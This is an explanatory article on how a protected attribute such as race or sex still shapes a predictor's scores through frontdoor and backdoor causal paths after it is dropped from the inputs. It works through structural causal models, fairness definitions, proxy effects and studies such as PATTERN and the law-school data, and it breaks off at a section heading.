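# How a protected attribute reaches a predictor through backdoor and frontdoor paths after it is removed from the inputs

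## Causal diagrams, protected attributes and the paths between them

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which decisions about people should not improperly depend. Lenders, courts, hospitals and welfare agencies use predictors, which are statistical models that turn recorded facts about a person into a score. People commonly try to keep a predictor fair by leaving the protected attribute out of its inputs, but the scores often still differ between groups. Researchers in causal fairness explain why with diagrams in which each variable is a point and each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. Two kinds of path, frontdoor and backdoor, connect the attribute to the score, and the methods for finding and removing bias depend on which kind produces the difference.

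The US federal prison system rates prisoners on a points scale called PATTERN, which estimates the risk that a person will return to custody or be arrested again within three years of release. Its scoring guide lists fifteen items, including age, criminal history, past violence, education and courses completed in prison, but not race. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) covers about 40,000 people who left federal prison in the year to September 2019, using scores that analysts later calculated from prison records. At the last assessment before release, Black men averaged 42.8 points on the general scale and white men 29.8. The medium and high risk categories included 59.1% of the Black men and 38.0% of the white men. The category now affects a prisoner's release date, because people in the two lower categories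 can earn five extra days of credit for every 30 days of approved courses and activities.

Part of the gap follows directly from how the scale assigns points. A man with 13 or more criminal history points receives 40 points on the scale, and a man with none or one receives 0; 33.2% of the white men were in that lowest band, compared with 12.1% of the Black men. Anyone under 26 receives 35 points and anyone over 60 receives 0, and the white men were older. It is harder to explain why race is associated with these items, and the explanation may differ between them. A man's race may have affected his criminal record, for instance through where the police patrol and whom they stop. It cannot have changed his date of birth, so the association between race and age in this cohort must have an earlier source.

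Within three years, 50.0% of the Black men and 43.2% of the white men returned to custody or were arrested again, so the gap alone does not prove the scores wrong. But when the National Institute of Justice compared men with equal scores, Black men were 6.6 percentage points less likely than white men to have either outcome.

### Equations, arrows and background causes

To separate explanations like these, researchers write down what they think determines each variable. A structural causal model does this with one equation for each recorded variable, which gives its value as a function of other variables and background factors. The background factors, called exogenous variables, arise outside the model. They are the only source of randomness in the system, so the model includes a probability distribution for them.

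Below, A is the protected attribute, Y is the outcome to be predicted, and Ŷ ("Y-hat") is the prediction. M is a mediator, a variable that A affects and that in turn affects Y or Ŷ. Z stands for confounders in the data, which are common causes of A and other variables. U stands for exogenous variables, which are usually missing from the data.

Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, illustrate the idea with a stylised model of admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, where men's admission rate was 14 percentage points above women's. Let A be 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, M be 1 for an application to a science department and 0 for arts, and Y be 1 for admission:

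- A = 1 if U₁ < 0.5, otherwise 0
- M = 1 if U₂ < 0.5 + 0.2 × A, otherwise 0
- Y = 1 if U₃ < 0.1 + 0 × A + 0.7 × M, otherwise 0

The three exogenous variables are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. U₂ represents a person's inclination towards science and U₃ the impression they leave at interview. Men apply to science with probability 0.7 and women with probability 0.5. Science admits 80% of applicants and arts 10%, whatever their sex. Overall, 59% of men and 45% of women are therefore admitted. This reproduces the 14-point gap even though sex has a coefficient of zero in the admission equation.

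A causal diagram shows the structure of such a model without the numbers. It has a point for every recorded variable and an arrow from one variable to another if the first may appear in the second's equation. A two-headed arrow joins two variables if the same exogenous variable enters both of their equations, or if their separate exogenous variables are correlated. An arrow only allows for dependence. The admissions diagram includes A → Y even though the coefficient is zero, because an analyst who has not seen the equations could not rule out the dependence. The analyst makes assumptions by leaving arrows out. Omitting A → Y assumes that no admission decision depended on sex itself, and omitting a two-headed arrow assumes that the two variables have no unrecorded common cause.

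Exogenous variables do not by themselves create backdoor paths. In the model above, the only path backwards from A leads to U₁ and ends there, because U₁ enters no other equation. Independent noise makes people differ from one another, but it cannot create an association between sex and choice of department.

A shared exogenous variable can produce an admissions gap between men and women that sex does not cause. Suppose that sex (A) has no effect on department (M), and that the same random number U₁ determines both, with M = 1 whenever U₁ < 0.5. Every man then applies to science and every woman to arts. Men's admission rate is 80% and women's is 10%, and the gap runs along the path A ← U₁ → M → Y, where Y is admission. Shared causes in real data are weaker than this, but they are why Plečko and Bareinboim draw two-headed arrows between race and age, and between race and gender, in their diagram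 of a reoffending dataset from Broward County, Florida.

### The prediction as a variable of its own

A trained model adds one more equation to the system:

Ŷ = f(M, Z)

Only the model's inputs have arrows into Ŷ. The outcome Y has its own causes, many of which are not model inputs, so Y and Ŷ can relate to the protected attribute in quite different ways.

Chiappa and Isaac (2019), in *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness*, give a case in which a prediction depends on the attribute although the outcome does not. Students on a music degree take a test at the start and another at the end. Unrecorded aptitude, U, raises both results. Examiners on the first test mark women below men of the same aptitude, but the second test is fair. With A = +1 for men and −1 for women, and every coefficient in their linear model set to 1, the first result is M = A + U and the final result is Y =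 U. The least-squares prediction of Y from M alone is Ŷ = M/2 = (A + U)/2. Men and women do equally well on the final test, but the average prediction is 0.5 for men and −0.5 for women.

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, also distinguish the outcome Y from the prediction Ŷ because Y may reflect past discrimination. If prejudice in hiring leaves some people without work and they default on loans as a result, a perfectly accurate Ŷ reproduces the effects of that prejudice.

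Y can also be the wrong target. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial tool that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care. The tool excludes race, and its predictions of next year's medical costs were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. At the score that triggers automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. A diagram of the tool therefore needs separate variables for cost, illness and the prediction.

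### Open and closed paths

A path is any sequence of variables joined by arrows, whichever way the arrows point. It is open if it can carry a statistical association from one end to the other, and closed otherwise. Whether it is open depends on which way the arrows point at each intermediate variable and on which variables the analyst conditions on. Conditioning on a variable means comparing only people who share the same value of it.

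In a chain, such as sex → department → admission, the arrows point the same way through the middle variable. This chain is open, so men's and women's overall admission rates differ. Conditioning on the middle variable, department, closes it. In the Berkeley model, men and women have the same 80% chance of admission among science applicants and the same 10% chance among arts applicants.

In a fork, the middle variable is a common cause of the other two. Chiappa and Isaac use the example exercise ← age → heart health. Older people may exercise less and have weaker hearts, so exercise and heart health are associated even if exercise does nothing for the heart. A fork is open until the analyst conditions on the common cause. Among people of the same age, age no longer creates an association between exercise and heart health.

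A collider is a variable on a path with two arrows pointing into it. Unlike other variables on a path, it blocks the path until we condition on it. The path sex → first test result ← aptitude is closed at first, since men and women on the music degree are equally able. If we condition on the first test result by selecting only students who scored exactly 0, the path opens. With M = A + U, the men in this group must have aptitude −1 and the women +1, because a woman needed more ability to reach the same mark. Sex and aptitude are therefore perfectly associated within the group. Conditioning on something that the collider causes also opens the path, usually to a lesser degree.

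A path is closed if the analyst conditions on a non-collider along it, or if it contains a collider and the analyst conditions on neither that collider nor any of its effects. Two variables are independent when every path between them is closed.

The same variable can be a collider on one path and an ordinary link on another. On the path from sex through the first test and aptitude to the final result, the first test is a collider, so sex and the final result are unrelated. On the path from sex through the first test to the prediction, it is a link in an open chain. The model therefore passes on a bias in the first test that did not affect the final result.

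### Interventions and counterfactuals

An open path shows that two variables are associated, but not that one causes the other. Researchers define a causal effect using an intervention, in which they replace a variable's equation with a fixed value and leave every other equation unchanged. For example, setting everyone's weekly exercise to three hours removes the arrow from age to exercise, so any difference in heart health between that and setting it to zero is due to exercise. In the variant of the admissions model where one random number determines both sex and department, setting A to 1 for everyone changes no applications or admissions, so none of the 70-point gap is an effect of sex.

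A counterfactual applies an intervention to one particular person, about whom something is already known. Kusner and colleagues set out the standard calculation, which has three steps:

1. Abduction: use what is known about the person to infer their exogenous variables.
2. Action: replace the equation for A with the alternative value.
3. Prediction: recompute everything downstream with the inferred exogenous variables.

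Suppose a woman on the music degree has a first result of 0.5. Since M = A + U and A is −1, her aptitude U must be 1.5 (abduction). Changing A to +1 (action) raises her first result to 2.5 and her predicted final result from 0.25 to 1.25, while her actual final result stays at 1.5 (prediction).

The counterfactual compares the woman with herself, not with a man who has the same record. A man whose first result was 0.5 has an aptitude of −0.5, and his prediction must also be 0.25 because the model has no other input. Comparing him with the woman therefore reveals nothing.

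Abduction rarely gives a single number. In the Berkeley model, a woman who applied to an arts department and was rejected has a U₂ between 0.5 and 1 and a U₃ between 0.1 and 1. Had she been a man, she would have applied to science if her U₂ was below 0.7, a 40% chance, and science would have admitted her if her U₃ was below 0.8, a chance of about 78%. Her overall chance of admission would therefore have been about 31%.

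The figure depends on assumptions in the equations that cannot be checked against admissions records. If a person's inclination towards science as a man were unrelated to their inclination as a woman, the model would have the same diagram and predict exactly the same data, but the woman's chance would be 54%. Plečko and Bareinboim cite a general theorem that observational data alone almost never determine counterfactuals. Counterfactual claims about a predictor therefore rest on assumptions that need support from outside the data.

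### Frontdoor and backdoor paths

A frontdoor path runs from A to the prediction, Ŷ, with every arrow pointing forwards. The direct path, A → Ŷ, exists only if A is an input. The path A → M → Ŷ is indirect, as with the biased first test. Intervening on A changes the prediction only along frontdoor paths.

A backdoor path from the protected attribute A to the prediction Ŷ begins with an arrow pointing into A. In Chiappa and Isaac's example, education influences both a job applicant's religious belief and the hiring decision, so the path is religion ← education → hiring. They consider this path unproblematic because the decision depends on education alone. That judgement does not automatically apply to other backdoor paths. The common cause may also be unrecorded, like U in A ← U → M → Ŷ.

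A path that starts with an arrow out of A and later reverses direction has a collider where it turns, so it is closed unless we condition on that collider. Comparing average predictions for two whole groups involves no such conditioning, so any gap between them comes from frontdoor paths, open backdoor paths, or both.

*Towards Counterfactual Fairness Through Auxiliary Variables* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the two terms in much this way. In its analysis, an exogenous cause shared by A and another input forms the backdoor path, and the arrow from A to the outcome is the frontdoor path. Together, the two paths let A influence a regression even after the modeller has dropped A from the inputs.

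A frontdoor path is a route through the diagram, and it exists whether or not the variables along it allow anyone to estimate an effect. Here "frontdoor", in one word, always refers to the route. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose framework all of this work uses, gave the name "front-door criterion" to a condition under which an analyst can estimate the effect of A on Y even though an unrecorded cause affects both. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) states the criterion for a set of recorded variables lying between A and Y. The set must intercept every directed path from A to Y, no open backdoor path may run from A to the set, and A must block every backdoor path from the set to Y. *Front-door Adjustment Beyond Markov Equivalence with Limited Graph Knowledge* (2023) applies a method of this kind to a credit dataset, with age as the protected attribute, to separate the effect of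 age on credit risk from the association that hidden common causes produce.

### Three definitions of fairness

Fairness through unawareness is the rule that a model is fair if A is not among its inputs:

Ŷ = f(M, Z)

A rule against using a protected attribute A as an input is easy to check and satisfy. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch agency that pays student grants used only three facts to score students' risk of making improper claims: type of education, age and distance from their parents' address. In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025), Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues sorted students from 2014 into clusters without using data on origin. In the cluster that the score flagged most often, 50% of students were "high risk" and an estimated 41% had a non-European migration background. In the cluster it flagged least often, the figures were 3% and 10%. The Dutch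 education minister apologised in 2024 for indirect discrimination. All three inputs were proxies, meaning they carried information about A into the prediction.

Statistical parity, which some authors call demographic parity, requires equal average predictions across groups:

E[Ŷ | A = 0] = E[Ŷ | A = 1]

PATTERN fails this test, with a 13-point gap between Black and white men. The test is blunt because it needs only predictions and group membership, not a causal diagram. The health-care tool that Obermeyer and colleagues studied nearly passes, with an average score at the 50th percentile for white patients and the 52nd for Black patients, even though the two groups are not similarly ill.

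Counterfactual fairness, the definition that Kusner and colleagues introduced, requires that a person's prediction would be the same had A been different. Write Ŷ(A←a) for the prediction after an intervention that sets A to a. For a person with attribute a and recorded values m and z, the condition is

P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | A = a, M = m, Z = z) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | A = a, M = m, Z = z)

for every possible prediction y and every alternative value a′. The probabilities reflect uncertainty about the person's exogenous variables after abduction. Kusner and colleagues illustrate a violation with an insurer that charges more for red cars. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents; people of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. The price rises with race through the colour of the car, and a driver of that race would have paid less, on average, had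 their race been different.

Kusner and colleagues also prove that a prediction is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that A does not affect, directly or indirectly. This rules out frontdoor paths but not backdoor paths, so a model can be counterfactually fair and still violate statistical parity. If one random number determines both sex and department, a predictor that uses only department would make the same prediction for each applicant had their sex been different, but it would still predict admission for far more men than women. A model can also satisfy statistical parity without being counterfactually fair. If a frontdoor path lowers one group's scores by as much as a backdoor path raises them, the group averages match, but individual members of that group still score lower because they belong to it.

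## Why removing the attribute from the inputs is not enough

Deleting the protected attribute A from a model's inputs removes only the direct arrow A → Ŷ from the causal diagram, where Ŷ is the prediction. A gap between groups can still appear in the predictions in three ways. First, A may change another input M, as in A → M → Ŷ. Second, an unrecorded cause U may affect both A and another input Z, as in A ← U → Z → Ŷ. Third, training without A can change the weights on the remaining inputs, which can produce a gap in the predictions where the outcome has none.

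### An employer's score

Imagine an employer that ranks job applicants by a score. A is 1 for applicants of one religion and 0 for everyone else. U is the region where the applicant grew up, which the employer does not record. Z is 1 if the applicant went to a selective school, and M is a rating based on references from past employers. The numbers are invented:

- U is a fair coin: 1 for one region, 0 for the other
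- A = 1 with probability 0.9 if U = 1, and 0.1 if U = 0
- Z = 1 with probability 0.75 if U = 1, and 0.25 if U = 0
- M = 2A + Z + noise
- Ŷ = 0.5M + Z

The noise has mean zero and is unrelated to the other variables. Religion does not affect which school an applicant attended, but both depend on region. Applicants with A = 1 get two extra points from their references. The equation does not specify why; past employers may have been prejudiced, or these applicants may have had better connections.

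The score satisfies fairness through unawareness, because A is not an input. To find the gap between the groups, start with region. Half of all applicants have A = 1, and 90% of those grew up in the region U = 1. The share of each group that went to a selective school is therefore

P(Z = 1 | A = 1) = 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7

P(Z = 1 | A = 0) = 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.3

The other averages follow from the equations for M and Ŷ.

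| Average | A = 1 | A = 0 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective school, Z | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| References, M | 2.7 | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| Score, Ŷ | 2.05 | 0.45 | 1.6 |

Part of the 1.6-point gap comes through the frontdoor path A → M → Ŷ. Substituting the equation for M into the score gives Ŷ = A + 1.5Z + half the noise, so the score still depends on A even though the employer removed it from the inputs. The rest comes through backdoor paths, because region links religion to schooling. Schooling affects the score both directly, along A ← U → Z → Ŷ, and through the references, along A ← U → Z → M → Ŷ. How much each path contributes cannot be worked out from the total alone.

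Deleting more inputs does not solve the problem. If the employer dropped the references and ranked applicants on schooling alone, the score would be counterfactually fair, because changing an applicant's religion would not change their school, but a gap of 0.4 would remain. If it dropped schooling and kept 0.5M, the gap would be 1.2, because selective schooling also improves references.

### How training without the attribute changes the weights

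The imaginary employer chose its weights by hand. Most predictors learn theirs from past data, and leaving out A then changes what they learn.

Chiappa and Isaac describe an example of this, a music degree where examiners mark women down on the ability test at the start. Let T be aptitude, with mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups, and let A again be +1 for men and −1 for women. The ability test result is X = A + T, and the final result, which the model must predict, is Y = T.

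The best linear prediction from X alone is X/2, which leaves a gap of 1 between two groups that do equally well. If the model also sees A, training finds a weight of 1 for X and −1 for A:

Ŷ = X − A = T

This prediction is exact and has no gap. The negative weight on A adds back the mark the examiners took from women and removes the mark the examiners gave to men.

Statisticians call the change in the weight on X, from 1 to one half, omitted-variable bias. When a regression leaves out a variable that would have had a weight of its own, the weights on the other variables shift to compensate:

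weight on X without A = weight on X with A + (weight on A × slope of A on X) = 1 + (−1 × ½) = ½

The slope measures how strongly a person's first result predicts their sex. A high mark is more likely to belong to a man, so the model without A discounts every high mark, including those that women earned. It gives the same compromise prediction to an able woman and a less able man with the same result, so a man and a woman of equal aptitude receive predictions one point apart.

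The gap depends on how biased the first test is. If X = αA + T, where α is the strength of the bias, the weight on X becomes 1/(1 + α²) and the gap becomes 2α/(1 + α²). A bias of 0.1 gives a gap of about 0.2, and a bias of 1 gives a gap of 1. A bias of 10 again gives a gap of only about 0.2, because the test result then mostly records sex and training gives it almost no weight. The gap is largest when an input carries a good deal of both useful information and bias.

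The gap in this example still arises through a frontdoor path, A → X → Ŷ. That path exists whether or not A is an input, but leaving A out removes the term that would have cancelled the path's effect. Chiappa and Isaac consider this a subtler problem with unawareness than the usual one, which is that some inputs are proxies for A. Deleting X as a proxy would not help, because X is the model's only evidence of aptitude.

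The same problem arises for the insurer that charges more for red cars. Kusner and colleagues represent a preference for red cars as X = αA + βT, where A is race and T is now aggressive driving, and the accident rate as Y = γT. They prove that a least-squares regression of accidents on X alone is not counterfactually fair, because a driver would have had a different X, and so a different price, had their race been different. With both X and A as inputs, the regression reduces to γT, and each driver's price depends only on their own aggression. In this model, any non-constant predictor that uses X alone is counterfactually unfair, so an insurer that removed race from its inputs would make prices depend on race.

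Including A has this effect only because accidents in the example do not depend on race. Kusner and colleagues add two cases in which the outcome does depend on the attribute. In one, housing is segregated by race, and heavier policing in some neighbourhoods leads to more arrests there. In the other, discrimination after graduation holds back people of one gender. A regression that includes A then reproduces the discrimination.

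Leaving A out in such cases can shift the discrimination onto a neutral input. In *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (2022), Ashurst, Carey and colleagues describe a model trained to score CVs from human reviewers' marks. Applicants have a degree in either maths or statistics. The degrees are equally valuable and every applicant deserves a 5, but the reviewers give men a 6 and women a 4. Men are 80% of the maths graduates and 20% of the statistics graduates. A model that sees only the degree and minimises squared error gives maths graduates 5.6 and statistics graduates 4.4. With gender as an input, it would have given the degree no weight but scored men two points above women.

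### When training adds a gap that the labels do not have

Ashurst and colleagues also work out in general when this can happen. They measure a gap as the difference between two groups' averages, and define introduced total variation as the size of the gap in the predictions minus the size of the gap in the outcome:

|E[Ŷ | A = 1] − E[Ŷ | A = 0]| − |E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y | A = 0]|

In the ability test, the value is 1 − 0 = 1. A positive value means the model has added to the disparity in its training labels, and zero means it has reproduced that disparity unchanged.

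A badly trained model can introduce almost any gap, so their theorems are about optimal predictors, those that do as well as possible given their inputs and their loss function (the penalty that training minimises). For loss functions in general, a diagram allows every optimal predictor to introduce a gap exactly when some input meets two conditions:

1. An open path connects the input to A.
2. The input can still help to predict Y when the model already has all the other inputs.

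If no input is connected to A, the predictions cannot differ between groups on average. If the only connected inputs do not help predict Y, an optimal predictor can ignore them. But most real datasets would have inputs that are connected to A and help predict Y.

The choice of loss function can greatly widen the gap between groups, even when the model never sees the protected attribute. Suppose a model predicts whether applicants will pass a hiring test, using only their degree. Among men, 80% studied maths and 20% statistics, and among women the shares are reversed. Maths graduates pass 51% of the time and statistics graduates 49%, so the pass rates of men and women differ by just 1.2 percentage points. A model that minimises squared error predicts pass probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, so its average predictions for men and women also differ by 1.2 points. A model that can only predict pass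 or fail, with the same penalty for every mistake, minimises its loss by predicting that all maths graduates pass and all statistics graduates fail. It therefore predicts a pass for 80% of men and 20% of women, a gap of 60 points.

Squared error and cross-entropy, the usual losses for predicting quantities and probabilities, belong to a class for which the best prediction is the expected outcome given the inputs. For this class, the diagram must meet two further conditions before training can favour an introduced gap. A must be missing from the inputs, and an open path must still connect A to the outcome after conditioning on all the inputs. In other words, knowing A must be able to improve the prediction. The proof is short:

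E[Ŷ | a] = E[ E[Y | inputs] | a ] = E[ E[Y | inputs, a] | a ] = E[Y | a]

The first equality holds because the prediction is the expected outcome. The second holds if knowing a in addition to the inputs doesn't change the expected outcome, either because A is already an input or because the inputs block every path between A and Y. The third follows from averaging over the inputs. If all three hold, each group's average prediction equals its average outcome, so there is no introduced gap.

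In the hiring test, the only path from gender to the result runs through the degree, which the model takes as input, so the second equality holds. It fails in the ability test because the first result X is a collider on the path A → X ← T → Y, and using X as an input opens that path.

So adding A to the inputs always removes the incentive to introduce a gap under these losses, whether or not the relationships are linear. Ashurst and colleagues check this on a version of the music degree with pass-or-fail tests. In this version, 95% of high-aptitude students and 5% of low-aptitude students pass the final test. All high-aptitude men pass the first test, but only 90% of high-aptitude women do. Without A, the best predictor under squared error has a gap of 0.04 between men and women, although their final results do not differ. Adding A reduces the gap to zero.

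Some individuals are still worse off after the change. The first test is less accurate for women, so the prediction for a woman who passed it falls from 0.905 to 0.903, while the prediction for a woman who failed it rises from about 0.10 to 0.14. Able women who passed might reasonably object that the model lowered their predictions because of their sex. The guarantee also disappears if someone uses a cut-off to turn the predictions into decisions, such as accepting everyone above 0.5, because that brings back the yes-or-no case.

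Introduced total variation can also miss a harm because it compares only group averages. In the example with biased reviewers, the gap in the labels is 2 points and the gap in the predictions is 0.72, so the measure is −1.28 and the model appears to have reduced the disparity. But the whole 0.72 comes through the choice of degree, which has no effect on the reviewers' marks. Ashurst and colleagues therefore define a second measure, which compares the effect along a particular path in the predictions with the effect along the corresponding path in the labels. They point out that the penalty on statistics graduates would be the same if the two-point difference came from something relevant to the job, such as men having more coding experience. The labels could then be fair, and the model would still score a degree lower because more women take it.

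Researchers generated random models with six variables to find out how often the conditions lead to a real gap. Of 1,000 models that met the conditions for general losses, 20% had an introduced gap above 0.01 under the yes-or-no loss. Of 1,000 that met the stricter conditions, 16% had one under a loss of the better-behaved class. Random probabilities are a poor guide to how common the problem is in lending or hiring, but the figures show that a diagram can rule out an incentive but can't confirm one without data.

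Adding A to the inputs is often not an option. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods for incomplete data, cites US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rules that require creditors to be fair without collecting or using an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. Without the attribute, a lender bound by these rules can neither make the correction nor directly measure the gap.

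### The law-school experiment

Kusner and colleagues gave an early demonstration on real records in 2017. They used a Law School Admission Council survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools to predict each student's first-year average grade from their earlier grade-point average (GPA) and their score on the law-school entrance exam (LSAT). They compared four models and measured accuracy by root-mean-square error (lower is better).

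| Model | What it uses | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | GPA, LSAT, race and sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | GPA and LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair Add | the parts of GPA and LSAT that race and sex do not predict | 0.918 |
| Fair K | an estimate of the student's underlying knowledge | 0.929 |

Leaving out race and sex made the predictions slightly less accurate, and the two models that Kusner and colleagues designed to be counterfactually fair were a little less accurate still. Accuracy does not measure whether a model treats students fairly, so they also estimated what each model would have predicted for the same students had their race or sex been different.

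No dataset records what a student's grades and test scores would have been if their race or sex had been different, so *Counterfactual Fairness* simulates them. The paper assumes that GPA, LSAT score and first-year law school grades all depend on race, sex and the student's knowledge, and that knowledge is independent of race and sex. It fits this causal model to a survey of law students, then uses the model to generate the students twice, once with their recorded race and sex and once with one of these changed. If a predictor is counterfactually fair, its predictions for the two sets should have the same distribution.

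The distributions for both the full model and the unaware model shifted whenever race changed, though the unaware model's shifted less. Neither shifted much when sex changed, because sex had little effect on GPA or LSAT in the fitted model. Deleting race therefore reduced its influence on the predictions, but race still affected them through grades and exam scores.

In the ability test, removing A from the inputs makes a fair model unfair. In the law-school experiment, however, the full model, which has access to race, did worse on the fairness test. The results differ because of the outcome being predicted. Kusner and colleagues assume that race affects first-year grades themselves, so the full model learns that effect too.

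The experiment is limited because its ground truth was an assumed model. The simulation treats every racial difference in exam scores as an effect of race on the scores, because it assumes that knowledge does not differ by race. If students of different races had on average received different schooling, and so differed in knowledge, the same records would imply different counterfactuals. Kusner and colleagues expect the criticism that a method will naturally look good on data that follow its own assumptions. They reply that researchers usually test causal methods this way, and that they wanted to see how the models behave on a limited sample when the assumptions are correct. The experiment is good evidence that unawareness can fail in a plausible model of law-school admissions, but weaker evidence about how much race affected predictions for the actual students.

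### Many weak proxies

Deleting the proxies as well, starting with the most obvious, works if one input carries most of the information about A, but often many inputs each carry a little.

Suppose a dataset has 25 yes-or-no inputs, each of which matches a person's group 60% of the time, with independent errors. Each input alone is a weak proxy, since a coin flip would match 50% of the time. But a majority vote of the 25 identifies the group correctly 85% of the time, and a vote of 101 such inputs does so about 98% of the time. If a developer deletes four of the 25, a vote of the remaining 21 is still correct 83% of the time.

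Inputs can also reveal A jointly when none of them reveals it alone. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) describes a case in a well-known German credit dataset. Some women in the data want a car loan and some are single, but no single woman wants a car loan, so a single applicant who wants one must be a man. In the paper's example, a model rates an applicant named Yahya as a good credit risk. Five facts about him are enough to guarantee that rating. His gender is not one of them, but being single and wanting a car loan are, so this explanation can apply only to men.

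Under one definition, an input is a proxy for the protected attribute A if its value, combined with some set of facts about other inputs, determines A when those facts alone do not. Checking each input separately would miss inputs that reveal A only in combination with others. The definition is strict because it relies on rules without exceptions. One unmarried woman applying for a car loan would break the rule that unmarried car-loan applicants are male, even though the two facts together would still be strong evidence that an applicant was male.

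Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, removed the protected attribute from several standard datasets and trained a classifier to recover it from all the remaining inputs together. They report the classifier's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recovery gives 1.

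| Dataset | Removed attribute | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| NIH chest X-rays | gender | 0.998 |
| Crime rates in US communities | race | 0.985 |
| Adult (US census, predicting income) | gender | 0.935 |
| German credit | age | 0.794 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | race | 0.694 |
| Folktables (US census, predicting employment) | race | 0.682 |

Deleting proxies one at a time has limits. With the X-rays, the inputs are pixels and no single pixel represents gender, so there is no column to remove.

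Strong proxies matter most when the training labels are biased. Ceccon and colleagues changed 20% of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones, retrained their models, and compared how often deserving people in each group received a favourable prediction. On Adult, the gap between men and women rose from 0.08 to 0.21. On Folktables, where the inputs reveal less about race, the gap between white people and others stayed at 0.05.

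Removing inputs one by one, starting with the one most correlated with the protected attribute, progressively reduced the harm from biased labels. Removing only the most correlated input made the predictions much fairer on Adult when the protected attribute was marital status, but made almost no difference on Folktables. Deleting an obvious proxy is therefore worth considering where one exists, but it does little when information about the attribute is spread thinly across the inputs.

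If the inputs reveal very little about A, unawareness may be the best policy. *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025) reports that it outperformed explicit fairness interventions in a lending simulation. The data were synthetic, and the paper cautions that the link between protected attributes and legitimate inputs may have been weaker than in real lending.

A protected attribute is harder to remove from text than from a table. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 CVs without names for jobs in Singapore and made 40 versions of each. The versions had the same qualifications and differed only in languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies. Large language models identified the intended ethnicity and gender with F1 scores, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, of 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and 0.911 to 0.980 for gender. They also tended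 to favour the CVs with details associated with Chinese and white men.

An employer would need to delete different details to hide different attributes. Removing languages cut one model's score for ethnicity from 0.972 to 0.130, while removing the other details had made little difference. Hobbies and activities revealed gender. Tan and colleagues chose the details because they were stereotypical, such as building PCs for men and baking for women, so real CVs would probably reveal less.

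A single line on an anonymised CV can be enough to convey an applicant's race to a model. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) describes an experiment that added membership of a college alumni network to anonymised CVs. The college was either historically Black, such as Howard University, or mostly white, such as Georgetown. A college also signals prestige and region, so models could treat the CVs differently for reasons other than race. But the bias fell significantly when the researchers removed the models' internal representation of race, which they had located using separate data.

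In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) gave language models 30 real job-seeker profiles with no personal details, and paired each profile with 40 German and Turkish names. Each model wrote a German CV for every pair, 1,200 in total. The researchers then deleted the names and contact details and neutralised gendered job titles, so that *Beraterin*, a female consultant, became *Berater*. A simple classifier that used only word frequencies could still reliably tell whether the original name was male or female, even on profiles it had not seen before. It relied on small differences in how often the models chose between formally neutral words with much the same meaning. Ethnicity left a much weaker trace. Since each profile was the same for every name, the gender signal came entirely from the models' response to the name, along a frontdoor path that the applicants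 had no part in.

In other cases the remaining proxies are inputs that the employer has good reason to use. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) tests a tool that flags decisions which would change if the explicit proxies for a protected attribute were neutral. Its measure of disparity is the ratio between two groups' rates of favourable decisions, which US regulators commonly expect to be at least 0.8. On the Adult dataset, correcting every flagged decision raised the ratio from 0.078 to 0.449 for sex and from 0.386 to 0.582 for race. The rest of the gap came through inputs that the tool treats as merit, such as education and hours worked, which are associated with sex and race.

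Instead of deleting such inputs, a developer could try to transform them so that they still predict the outcome but no longer reveal the group. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no set of features can keep its predictive signal after losing enough group information to make every model built on it fair. Features that lose only part of the group information can still be useful, but the more the groups' outcome rates differ, the more fairness a developer must give up to keep the same predictive signal.

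## Drawing the diagram and deciding which paths are permitted

A path from religion or race to a score may carry prejudice, relevant skill or both, and whoever builds or audits the model has to decide which paths to allow. They draw the causal diagram from their beliefs about what affects what, which evidence can sometimes correct. They then label its paths according to their beliefs about what is fair, which data cannot determine.

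### From a list of variables to labelled paths

The work has five steps:

1. List the variables, including ones that nobody recorded and the rule that decided who entered the dataset.
2. Sort them into A, Y, M and Z. M holds anything that A may affect. Z holds variables that A does not affect but that are associated with it. Mark which variables the model takes as inputs.
3. Draw an arrow wherever one variable might enter another's equation, and a two-headed arrow wherever two variables might share an unrecorded cause. Leave one out only for a stated reason.
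4. Write down every open path from A to the prediction, Ŷ.
5. Label each path permitted or forbidden, and record why.

In the employer's score, A is religion, and the inputs are selective schooling, Z, and the rating from references, M. The employer chose the weights by hand, so there is no Y yet, although later job performance could serve as one. Region, U, is unrecorded and affects both religion and schooling. Three open paths run from A to the score, and people can argue for or against permitting each one without changing any equation.

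| Path | A reason to permit it | A reason to forbid it |
|---|---|---|
| A → M → Ŷ | The references describe better work | Past employers were prejudiced |
| A ← U → Z → Ŷ | Selective schools teach skills the job needs | One region got few selective schools because of its people's religion |
| A ← U → Z → M → Ŷ | Past employers valued those skills too | Past employers favoured the school's name, whatever the work was like |

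### The Standard Fairness Model

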